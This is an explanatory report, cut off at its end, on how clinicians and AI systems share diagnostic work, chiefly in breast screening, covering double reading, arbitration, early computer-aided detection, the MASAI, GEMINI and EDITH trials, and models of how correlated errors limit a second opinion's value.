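# Roles and final authority in human–AI teams for clinical diagnosis

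## How diagnoses are checked by a second person

In a human–AI team for clinical diagnosis, a clinician and an AI system each give an opinion on the same scan, slide or case history. Someone has to decide when the AI's opinion is used, what happens if the two disagree, and who makes the final decision. Hospitals faced similar questions well before AI, whenever one person checked another's diagnosis. Breast screening has unusually explicit rules for such checks, and much of the research on diagnostic AI is also done there, so its procedures are a good place to begin.

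### One mammogram, two readers

A woman of 59 attends routine screening in England, where a mammographer takes X-ray images of her breasts (mammograms). Within two weeks, a first reader examines the images. A reader is anyone who examines an image or case and gives an opinion on it; here it may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a radiographer with advanced training. The first reader records either that nothing looks suspicious or that the woman should come back. In a process called double reading, a second reader then examines the same images and also records an opinion.

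If neither reader sees anything suspicious, the woman receives a normal result and is invited to the next screening round three years later. If both recommend recall, the service normally calls her back to a clinic for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall her or return her to routine screening.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The two readers disagreed about only roughly 3.4% of the women. Recall is not a diagnosis, and only about one in five of the women the centres finally recalled had cancer.

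England's national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes double reading compulsory and specifies much of how it is done. Each reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year. Both readers may be radiographers, but a single arbitrator who settles their disagreements must work at consultant level. Each service chooses which cases go to arbitration, and one that recalls too many women may even send cases where both readers want a recall. Even without AI, the system accepts some opinions that don't count towards the result. A trainee can enter an opinion, but the software ignores it when working out the outcome.

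In European breast cancer screening, the standard is for two people to read each case and an arbiter to settle disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The evidence document for the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC) guidelines also allows the two readers to discuss a disagreement until they reach consensus, without a third person.

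### How to measure a reader

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women. The counts below are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Cancer diagnosed at this screen or before the next is due | No cancer diagnosed in that time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 336 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,584 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear, here 9,584 of 9,920, or 96.6%. The recall rate is 400 of 10,000, or 4%. Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 64 of 400, or 16%. The 16 women in the second row have interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

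Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Because so few of the women have cancer, a change of half a percentage point in specificity affects about 50 women here, while a change of ten points in sensitivity affects eight. Those eight may have far more at stake, so neither figure is enough on its own to determine which reader is better.

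Some interval cancers occur without any mistake by the reader, because the tumour grew after the screen or was not visible on the images. English services review the earlier mammograms to classify each case, and *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* recommends these reviews particularly to help readers learn.

### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) provides the largest English evidence, covering a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 centres. The main figures here come from a summary on the blog Radiology Monthly (2019). First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration cut this to 4.08%, so the full procedure recalled fewer women than the first readers would have alone. It also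 found more cancer. Of 7,055 cancers, 627 (8.9%) were found only because the second reader flagged them.

The single-reader figure is hypothetical, since every first reader knew that a colleague would look at the same images. The extra cancers were also more often ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, which made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader caught and 22.0% of the others. Cooper and colleagues point out that finding more small and low-grade disease may help women or may lead to treatment of tumours that would never have harmed them.

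Without arbitration, a second reader adds more false alarms for each extra cancer found. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screens in which either reader alone could recall a patient. The second reader found 82 cancers beyond the first reader's 616 but also added 530 false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

Arbitration removes many of those false alarms, but an arbitrator can also dismiss a real cancer. In another Dutch series, *Discrepant screening mammography assessments*, a third radiologist retrospectively reviewed the cases on which two readers had disagreed. Following that radiologist's decisions would have reduced the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%. The loss in sensitivity might be smaller in live practice, where an arbitrator knows that a woman is waiting for the result, but I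 see no reason to assume it would vanish.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports 911 interval cancers after 487,118 double-read screens in Norway. In 735 of these cases, about 81%, both readers had passed the images, so a better rule for settling disagreements could not have helped those women. In another 117, at least one reader had flagged the images, but the readers' consensus meeting dismissed them. In the remaining 59, the woman had come back for tests and the clinic had cleared her.

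### Four things called a second opinion

People use "second opinion" for at least four arrangements:

- A blinded second reading, in which the second reader forms an opinion without seeing the first.
- An unblinded review, in which the second reader knows the first opinion while examining the case.
- A consultation, in which the clinician in charge of a patient asks a colleague for a view.
- An opinion that the patient seeks from another doctor.

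A programme applies the first two to every case, whereas consultations and patients' requests are selective. Physicians tend to ask about cases that are difficult or have serious consequences, so the rate of disagreement in consultations can't be compared directly with the 3.4% in English screening. A screening service also has a rule for what happens after a disagreement, but a physician who consults a colleague is usually free to ignore the advice, and a patient with two conflicting opinions has to choose which doctor to believe. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, write that a colleague whose wrong advice changes a correct diagnosis shares responsibility for the error.

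Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader, known as blinding, affects how often cases go to arbitration. English screening software can show only the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion, and national guidance lets each service decide whether to use blinding. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference. If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the woman goes to the clinic without arbitration. Final recall rates were accordingly a little lower with blinding, 3.96% against 4.16%, with no clear difference in cancers detected. Part of that gap probably reflects differences between centres, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to influence them, also recalled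 fewer women where the second reader was blinded. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity* (2015), a Dutch comparison without arbitration, found that blinding instead raised the referral rate, from 2.8% to 3.3%, and also raised sensitivity.

### Two kinds of AI

Most of the evidence on AI in diagnosis concerns two rather different kinds of system.

An image classifier learns from a large collection of images with known diagnoses. Given a new image, it returns a score for how likely disease is, and often marks the regions that look suspicious. To turn the score into an opinion, someone has to set a threshold above which the system counts as recommending recall. Lowering that threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The marks also need careful interpretation, because only some systems are trained to locate disease. Others produce a heat map afterwards to show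 which parts of the image affected the score. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a test on chest X-rays in which some heat-map methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 for locating disease, where 1 would be perfect.

A large language model is an AI system trained on text. A physician can describe a case to it, including symptoms, examination findings and test results, and it returns a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. This resembles a consultation more than a second reading. The physician can question the reasons, which isn't possible with a score alone, but the model generates the reasons as text too and can write a persuasive one for a wrong diagnosis. The two kinds of system are becoming less distinct, because vision–language models take in images and draft written reports. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*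 describes early drafts as clinically acceptable under constrained conditions.

### Computer-aided detection, from 1998

Radiologists have worked with an earlier form of image AI for more than 25 years. In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the M1000 ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of California. The device scanned mammogram films with a laser, searched the digital images for signs of cancer and displayed markers over suspicious areas. This technique became known as computer-aided detection.

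The ImageChecker was designed to be used after the radiologist had read the films in the usual way. The radiologist then switched it on, looked at the marked areas and checked them on the original films. Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* described a later version as a second reader, but the system did not diagnose the woman, and the decision was the radiologist's alone. If the radiologist dismissed a mark, the case did not go to arbitration.

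Expectations for computer-aided detection in mammography were high. The FDA (1998) announced that, in the manufacturer's own studies, the device had raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The agency estimated that radiologists overlooked about ten of the 20 cancers they missed, so the device would have had to catch most of those ten to achieve this gain. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payments for computer-aided detection in 2002. The technology was used in fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and in 74% of those among Medicare patients by 2008.

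Results in ordinary practice were much weaker. Seven US facilities installed the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% while biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers after installation, so the rise could easily have been due to chance. A larger analysis, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. At centres that adopted the technology, recall rates rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and sensitivity did not change.

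In records of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without computer-aided detection. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change this result. It is therefore less likely that radiologists in the early years, who worked with film and unfamiliar software, just needed better images and more practice. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). This last result comes from a subgroup and deserves caution, and none of these US comparisons was randomised.

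The promise faded because early laboratory studies counted how many cancers the software marked in selected images, but a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Useful marks were also very rare. Even if the software let a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, which is an optimistic assumption, it would also place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's images. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false marks may well dismiss a correct one. The absence of a mark could also do harm. In a large reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when the software had not marked it.

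A randomised English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), gave a more favourable result. Most of the 31,057 women had their films read both by two readers and by one reader with the software. Two readers detected 199 of 227 cancers and recalled 3.4% of women, while one reader with the software detected 198 and recalled 3.9%. This trial tested whether software could replace the second reader, whereas the US studies tested whether it improved on a radiologist already working alone. The results may also differ because English readers recalled far fewer women before software was added. A systematic review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, considered this trial alongside three other studies, two American and one British, whose results partly conflicted and allowed no firm conclusion.

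The 1998 ImageChecker already included a neural network, the learning method behind current image classifiers, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*. Newer systems use much larger networks, which learn the relevant features from labelled images and depend less on features that engineers specify. The change in output matters at least as much for the division of work. A system that scores a whole examination can stand in for a reader, and a programme can send its disagreements with a human to arbitration. This was impossible with marks that only drew the radiologist's attention. The old US results therefore don't carry over directly to systems in such roles, but they are still a reason for caution about any newer product that works by showing marks to a radiologist who reads alone.

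## The positions an AI reader can take

An AI system that scores a whole examination can fill several positions in a diagnostic service, and researchers often use one name for quite different ones. Four questions tell them apart:

- When does the AI's opinion arrive: before, during or after the human reading?
- Can either reader see the other's opinion while forming their own?
- What does the AI's opinion trigger?
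- Can the AI close a case that no human has read?

The image classifiers discussed here receive only images, not human opinions, so in practice the second question is about what the humans can see. But a language model does receive a human opinion when a physician types in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms.

| Role | When the opinion arrives | What the human readers see | What it triggers | Can it close a case alone? |
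|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the second reader | With or after the first human reading | Usually nothing until they have given their own opinion | Arbitration, if the AI and the human disagree | No |
| Extra reader after the humans | After they have decided | The AI's opinion, in flagged cases only | Another human review of a case they had cleared | No |
| Aid during reading | While they read | Marks, a score or both | Nothing automatic | No |
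| Triage | Before they read | Sometimes the score | The number of human readers, or the order of the queue | No, if a human still reads every case |
| Sole reader of some cases | Before any human would read | Nothing, because they never get the case | The result itself | Yes |

An AI that replaces the second reader has a good deal of influence even though it can't close a case. If one radiologist and the AI both judge a woman's images normal, she receives a normal result after only one person has looked at them.

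### What "second reader" can mean

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and sorted them by the AI's role. In the most common arrangement, the AI replaced one radiologist and another human settled any disagreement. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, tested this in live screening. One radiologist plus the AI detected 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.80% of the women, while two radiologists detected 4.50 per 1,000 and recalled 2.93%. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. ScreenTrustCAD also tested adding the AI to both radiologists, which raised detection to 4.84 per 1,000 and recalls to 3.1%.

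Other studies have no arbitrator. In a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, a woman counted as recalled if either the AI or the single radiologist flagged her. Detection was the same as with two radiologists, but the recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%. Both figures are unusually high because of the local population, and the second is an upper limit, since a consensus meeting would have dismissed some of those recalls. Even so, the same software could look acceptable or useless depending on who resolves its disagreements with the radiologist.

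de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, simulated a narrower substitution. The AI counted as the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman, and in every other case a human second reader examined the images as usual. Even the ImageChecker went by the name of second reader. A hospital that is offered a "second reader" therefore knows very little until it learns what follows a disagreement.

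### MASAI: triage and an aid together

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 before any radiologist looked at the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second of these two could see the first one's opinion, which is normal practice in that region.

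The radiologists saw the risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were supposed to look at the images before switching the marks on.

The main results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
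|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%.

The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported screening would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that a service can cut its readings by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers, but weak evidence that interval cancers fall.

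Most of MASAI's gain in sensitivity comes from extra cancers detected at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 detected at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. The second possibility looked more worrying in the earlier analysis, where radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. In the final results, however, sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

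In MASAI, the AI had no vote and the radiologists knew its score when they formed their opinions, so it was not an independent reader paired with a radiologist. If the radiologist cleared a woman with a score of 9, she received a normal result, and no arbitrator looked into why the score was high. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected readers who knew the risk to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. We can't determine from the trial how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the extra reader for high-risk examinations.

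Radiologists in the MASAI trial used their own judgment as well as the AI's scores. They were told to recall the 1% of women at highest risk except where the AI was obviously wrong. In the earlier analysis, this group included 490 examinations, and the radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer. The trial used one AI product, and a single centre did all the reading. Most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, so a service with less experienced readers might not be able to rely on one reader for 92% of its examinations, as MASAI did.

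### An extra check after the human readers

The GEMINI study in Grampian, Scotland, gave its AI a much smaller role. Two radiologists or other trained readers examined the images of each of 10,889 women, with arbitration where needed, all without seeing the AI's result. The software revealed its result only if that result was to recall the woman and the humans had decided not to. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case again, with the suspicious areas outlined. The AI could prompt another review, but it could not remove a human reading or cancel a recall.

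The AI reader flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those had cancer. The service had found another 106 cancers without the AI. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so human readers had noticed something and dismissed it.

The service needed about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer found, but 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Three of the 11 cancers came from these short reviews. In just over half of the dismissed cases, the readers compared the images with the woman's earlier mammograms and saw no notable change. The AI had no access to those earlier images, and giving it access might remove many of the false alarms.

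An extra reader of this kind only adds work. Here it added about 6%, and recalls rose by 11%. de Vries and colleagues therefore simulated combining it with the partial substitution described above. They estimated that this would still detect the additional cancers, leave the recall rate about the same and cut human readings by up to 31%. The saving would be 19% if three people reviewed each flagged case instead of one. The calculation assumes that a first reader would work just as carefully knowing that most cases no longer had a human second reader. The software also couldn't process about one examination in ten. Nobody yet knows whether the 11 cancers would otherwise have appeared between screens, because the three-year follow-up is not available.

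Pathologists in Wales tested a similar check on stomach biopsies. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on 848 cases from three health boards after a pathologist had reported each one. When the AI found something the report did not mention, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case. They confirmed eight missed lesions. One was an adenocarcinoma that the original report had described as a benign ulcer. The other seven were intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer, and those patients went on to surveillance.

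The check was clearly valuable for the patient with the misread ulcer. The study's claim that the AI detected all 40 malignancies is less certain, because the experts reviewed only the cases where the AI and the report differed, so a cancer that both had missed would not be counted. The experts also knew what the AI had flagged, and several of the study's authors work for the company that makes the AI.

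Aslam and colleagues also simulated a form of triage in which the AI only changed the order of the queue and a pathologist still read every biopsy. Six of the 40 malignancies were in the routine queue, where reports typically took 15 to 30 working days, and the AI would have moved all six forward. A false alarm in such a system makes other patients wait somewhat longer, which is a much smaller risk than using the same score to decide that nobody needs to look at a biopsy.

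### Letting the AI close a case

In MASAI's earlier analysis, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one in every 5,000 examinations. A service short of radiologists could reasonably ask whether a human needs to read these examinations. If the AI had cleared them without a radiologist, the service would have avoided a large share of its remaining readings but missed six of the group's 244 screen-detected cancers.

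The simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed had similar results. In a Swedish study of 14,772 three-dimensional mammograms, automatically clearing the lowest-risk examinations reduced recalls from 3.6% to 2.8% and detection from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000, or about six fewer cancers in total. In a Danish simulation with 114,421 examinations, the AI cleared those with the lowest scores and recalled those with the very highest without a human reading, while two radiologists read the rest. Detection fell only slightly, from 6.91 to 6.81 cancers per 1,000, and recalls fell from 2.5% to 2.1%.

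Lång and colleagues cite legal uncertainty about this as one reason for leaving every recall decision to radiologists. Outside breast screening, AI already works as the sole reader. In the United States, an AI called IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness, and patients with a negative result don't go on to an eye specialist. Fewer than 15% of people with diabetes get the recommended yearly check, so the alternative to the AI is often no examination. An AI that misses some disease can still be a great improvement on that, whereas in European breast screening the alternative is two trained readers.

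### Comparing the roles, and the EDITH trial

Sossavi and colleagues pooled their studies by role. With triage, detection stayed level, recalls fell by 11%, and initial readings fell by between 44% and 70%. Detection also stayed level when AI replaced the second reader, but the effect on recalls varied widely with the threshold and the arbitration rule, and arbitration may use up some of the saved effort. Only two studies tested AI as an aid during reading, too few to draw a conclusion. Most of the 13 studies were simulations on old records, which can show what the AI would have flagged but not how radiologists would have changed their behaviour.

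In AI-STREAM, a prospective Korean study of AI as an aid, a single radiologist detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. That is a better result than most US services got from older computer-aided detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect across AI-STREAM, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. I think that advice is right, because an average over an aid, a triage system and a replacement reader doesn't describe anything a hospital could install.

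Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported breast screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the Capital Region of Denmark uses AI routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while readings fell by a third. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study allocated women at random, so differences between the groups of women or the radiologists may explain part of these gains.

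The UK has chosen to run a larger trial first. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, about six months later than planned. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* gives a total of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, sets out three groups:

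- Two human readers examine the images, as now.
- One human reads first and the AI takes the second reader's place.
- The AI reads first, and its result determines whether one or two humans read. They can see that result, and a very high score always sends the case to arbitration.

At least one human will read every image. The automatic arbitration lets the AI trigger a compulsory further review, which it couldn't do in MASAI, where a high score brought only a second reader and an instruction.

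EDITH is valuable because it tests two roles in the same centres, with each centre using one AI product for both. But the planned analysis compares each role with double reading, not with each other. To count as a meaningful improvement, an AI group must detect at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and add no more than two recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers will take years longer to count.

In one group described in University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the AI replaces a human expert. The sheet accurately tells women that the AI will look for cancers the NHS expert might have missed, but they could easily mistake this for an extra check like GEMINI's. To see the difference, a woman would have to notice that the sheet mentions two experts for standard screening and only one for this group.

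### Gatekeeper or second opinion

*Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) presents a mathematical model of where to place an AI. As a gatekeeper, the AI examines every patient first and only those it flags see a specialist, so it is the sole reader of every case it clears. As a second opinion, it reads the case after the specialist has examined the patient. The specialist makes the final decision in every case that reaches them.

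The model treats the earlier opinion as an anchor that the later one may or may not displace. Suppose that the AI flags a patient and the specialist then finds nothing. Either the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm, or the patient is ill and the specialist missed it. The specialist's negative opinion prevails with probability

min{1, (1 − p)(1 − β) ÷ [p(1 − α)]}

where p is the chance of disease before anyone examines the patient, β is the AI's specificity and α is the specialist's sensitivity. The top of the fraction is the chance of a false alarm and the bottom is the chance of a miss. If a false alarm is more likely, the specialist always clears the patient. If a miss is three times as likely, the specialist clears the patient only a third of the time and otherwise accepts the AI's result.

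The following table applies the model to 1,000 patients, using invented accuracy figures. The specialist detects 80% of disease cases and the AI detects 90%, and both have a specificity of 90%.

| | Missed, if 10% are ill | False positives, if 10% are ill | Missed, if 60% are ill | False positives, if 60% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 20 | 90 | 120 | 40 |
| AI as gatekeeper | 28 | 9 | 96 | 28 |
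| AI as second opinion | 24 | 27 | 44 | 52 |

Among low-risk patients, the gatekeeper removes 81 false positives but adds eight missed diagnoses. Among high-risk patients, the second opinion prevents 76 missed diagnoses but adds 12 false positives. This matches the general pattern Dai and Singh describe, in which a gatekeeper suits low-risk groups and a second opinion suits high-risk groups where a missed diagnosis does serious harm.

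A gatekeeper can also reduce missed diagnoses, as it does here among the high-risk patients, because its flag sometimes persuades a specialist who would have cleared an ill patient. This requires an AI that is more sensitive than the specialist and a starting risk that is high enough, at least about 47% with these figures. Under some conditions in the model, using no AI is the best choice for patients at intermediate risk, even though their diagnoses are the most uncertain, because the distortion from the order of opinions can outweigh the information another opinion adds.

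Dai and Singh also applied the model to data from glaucoma patients. Where specialists often missed the disease and a miss was costly, a sensitive AI used as a second opinion cut the expected cost of errors by 38% to 68%. Where specialists were already very sensitive, using AI for everyone could make matters worse.

I would treat the model as a guide to what a designer should measure, not as a prediction. It assumes that the specialist and the AI make errors independently, and it accounts for the consequences of errors but not for the specialist time that a gatekeeper saves. Its rule for disagreements is also odd, because any distortion favours the later opinion, whereas anchoring normally means a pull towards the first. By the model's own measure of strength, the specialist always accepts a stronger later opinion and sometimes accepts a weaker one. The AI in MASAI was not a gatekeeper in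 the model's sense, because a radiologist still read the examinations that it scored as low risk.

### Separate tasks for humans and AI

Some researchers would prefer clinicians and AI to share less of the work. The US medical researchers Rajpurkar and Topol described three ways to divide it in a New York Times opinion piece, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises. In the first, the clinician interviews and examines the patient, then the AI analyses the findings. In the second, the AI proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan, and the clinician adjusts it to the patient's circumstances. In the third, the AI handles some routine cases alone, such as normal chest X-rays and low-risk mammograms, while clinicians concentrate on difficult ones.

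The argument for separation is that clinicians often use an AI's advice poorly. In a trial with written cases, a language model alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in their experiment, yet giving radiologists its output did not materially improve their results and made them slower. They concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should decide a case alone. There is also some support for the order of tasks in the first arrangement, since an AI's diagnostic accuracy fell, in some cases from 82% to 63%, when it interviewed the patient itself.

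One objection is that somebody has to identify the routine cases before a clinician has seen them. That sorting is itself a diagnosis, and if the AI does it, no clinician will see its worst mistakes. A service could have humans read a random sample of the cleared cases, but with one cancer in 5,000 low-risk mammograms, the sample would have to be very large for the service to notice a problem.

Language models' answers can also depend on details with no medical meaning. Gilbert + Tobin describe an experiment in which researchers added typing errors or extra spaces to patients' messages, or changed the messages' tone or the patient's stated gender. On average, about 7% of recommendations switched from seeking medical help to managing at home. A model working alone on such messages could turn away people who need care, without a clinician who might notice the mistake. This finding doesn't apply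 to image classifiers, which have other weaknesses.

Clinicians do seem able to combine their judgment with an AI's in some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI assistance in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In both, the AI points to something in an image that the clinician can check immediately. A persuasive written argument for a diagnosis is harder for a physician to check, so the case for giving the physician and the AI separate tasks may be stronger there than in screening.

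## Why a differing opinion can add value

A second opinion can improve a decision only where it differs from the first. In the English screening records, the two readers disagreed about 3.4% of women. For everyone else, the second reader agreed with the first and found no extra cancers.

A second reader's differing opinion adds value only if that reader is right in some of the cases where the first is wrong. This depends partly on the second reader's accuracy and partly on error correlation, the degree to which the two readers make mistakes on the same cases. If both readers find the same 80% of cancers, for example, the second finds none that the first missed.

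### How correlated misses reduce the gain

Suppose that two readers examine the same women and either one can trigger a recall. A cancer then goes undetected only if both miss it. If m1 and m2 are the readers' miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a cancer is

m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

The first term is how often both readers would miss a cancer by chance, and the second adds the shared misses beyond that. φ is 0 if the readers' misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cancers. A researcher can estimate φ from data by subtracting m1·m2 from the rate at which both readers miss, then dividing the result by the square root. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, a statistical paper on diagnostic tests, defines the coefficient equivalently for sensitivities.

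For two readers who each miss 20% of cancers, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16.

| φ | Both readers miss | Combined sensitivity | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

At φ = 0.5, the second reader still finds 80% of all cancers but only 40% of those the first reader missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in laboratory tests. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people whose first result was negative.

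A less accurate partner can therefore be more useful. A second reader who misses 40% of cancers, but whose misses are independent of the first reader's, would bring combined sensitivity to 92%. A second reader who is as accurate as the first, but whose misses correlate with the first reader's (φ = 0.5), would bring it only to 88%.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If both readers have a specificity of 95% and their false alarms are independent, the share of healthy women recalled rises from 5% to 9.75%, because only 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) are cleared by both readers. Among 10,000 women of whom 80 have cancer, the second reader would find about 13 more cancers and add about 470 false alarms.

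Correlation also limits the rise in false alarms. With a φ of 0.5 among healthy women, the rate would increase only to about 7.4%. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that φ can differ between people with and without the disease, so a service needs to measure it in both groups. The best partner would miss different cancers from the first reader but raise the same false alarms.

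All of these figures apply when one flag is enough for a recall. If a recall required flags from both readers, two independent readers would have a sensitivity of only 64% and would recall 0.25% of healthy women. Arbitration gives results between those of the two rules, because the arbitrator recalls only some of the women flagged by just one reader.

### Human and AI readers of the same mammograms

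In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on past images from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. They then simulated using it in place of the second reader. Their count of 2,001 cancers includes those found at the original screen, interval cancers and those found at the next routine screen, about three years later.

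One human and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found. Of these, 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40 were high-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade in situ. The AI was thus a better partner for the first reader overall, but replacing the second human with the AI would have missed some serious cancers that the current system catches.

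| | Two humans | One human and the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, services that arbitrate every recall | 8.7 | 10.2 | +17.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, services that arbitrate only disagreements | 8.5 | 10.2 | +20.2% |
| Human screening reads | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total reader time, in equivalent single reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

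Reader time falls less than the number of screening reads does, because arbitration is slow. Kelly and colleagues counted one arbitration read as five ordinary ones, based on earlier averages of 132 seconds for arbitration and 25 seconds for an ordinary read. The remaining work may also require the staff who are hardest to find, since not every screening reader can arbitrate.

These figures allow a rough estimate of φ. The first reader flagged 43.7% of the 2,001 cancers and the AI flagged 54.1%. If their misses were independent, the pair would have flagged about 74%. The detection rate of 10.2 per 1,000 women corresponds to only about 59%, which implies a φ of around 0.6. φ is probably this high partly because many of the cancers found three years later were tiny or absent at the original screen, so neither reader could have seen them.

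The AI added much more than the second human partly because it would have recalled more women: 6.5%, against 5.5% for the first reader. A human who recalled more women would also find more cancers. The comparison also favours the AI because second readers at four of the five services could see the first reader's opinion, which made them less independent.

The gain in detection is also an upper limit, because Kelly and colleagues modelled it before arbitration. The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers but located the precise lesion in only 58% of those. An arbitrator who looks at the wrong spot and sees nothing there could reasonably decide not to recall the woman.

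### Pooling physicians' and language models' diagnoses

A mammogram reader chooses between recalling a woman and clearing her, but a physician with a difficult case may face hundreds of possible diagnoses, so two people can both be wrong and still disagree. If the wrong answers differ from one another, having several opinions makes the correct diagnosis easier to recognise.

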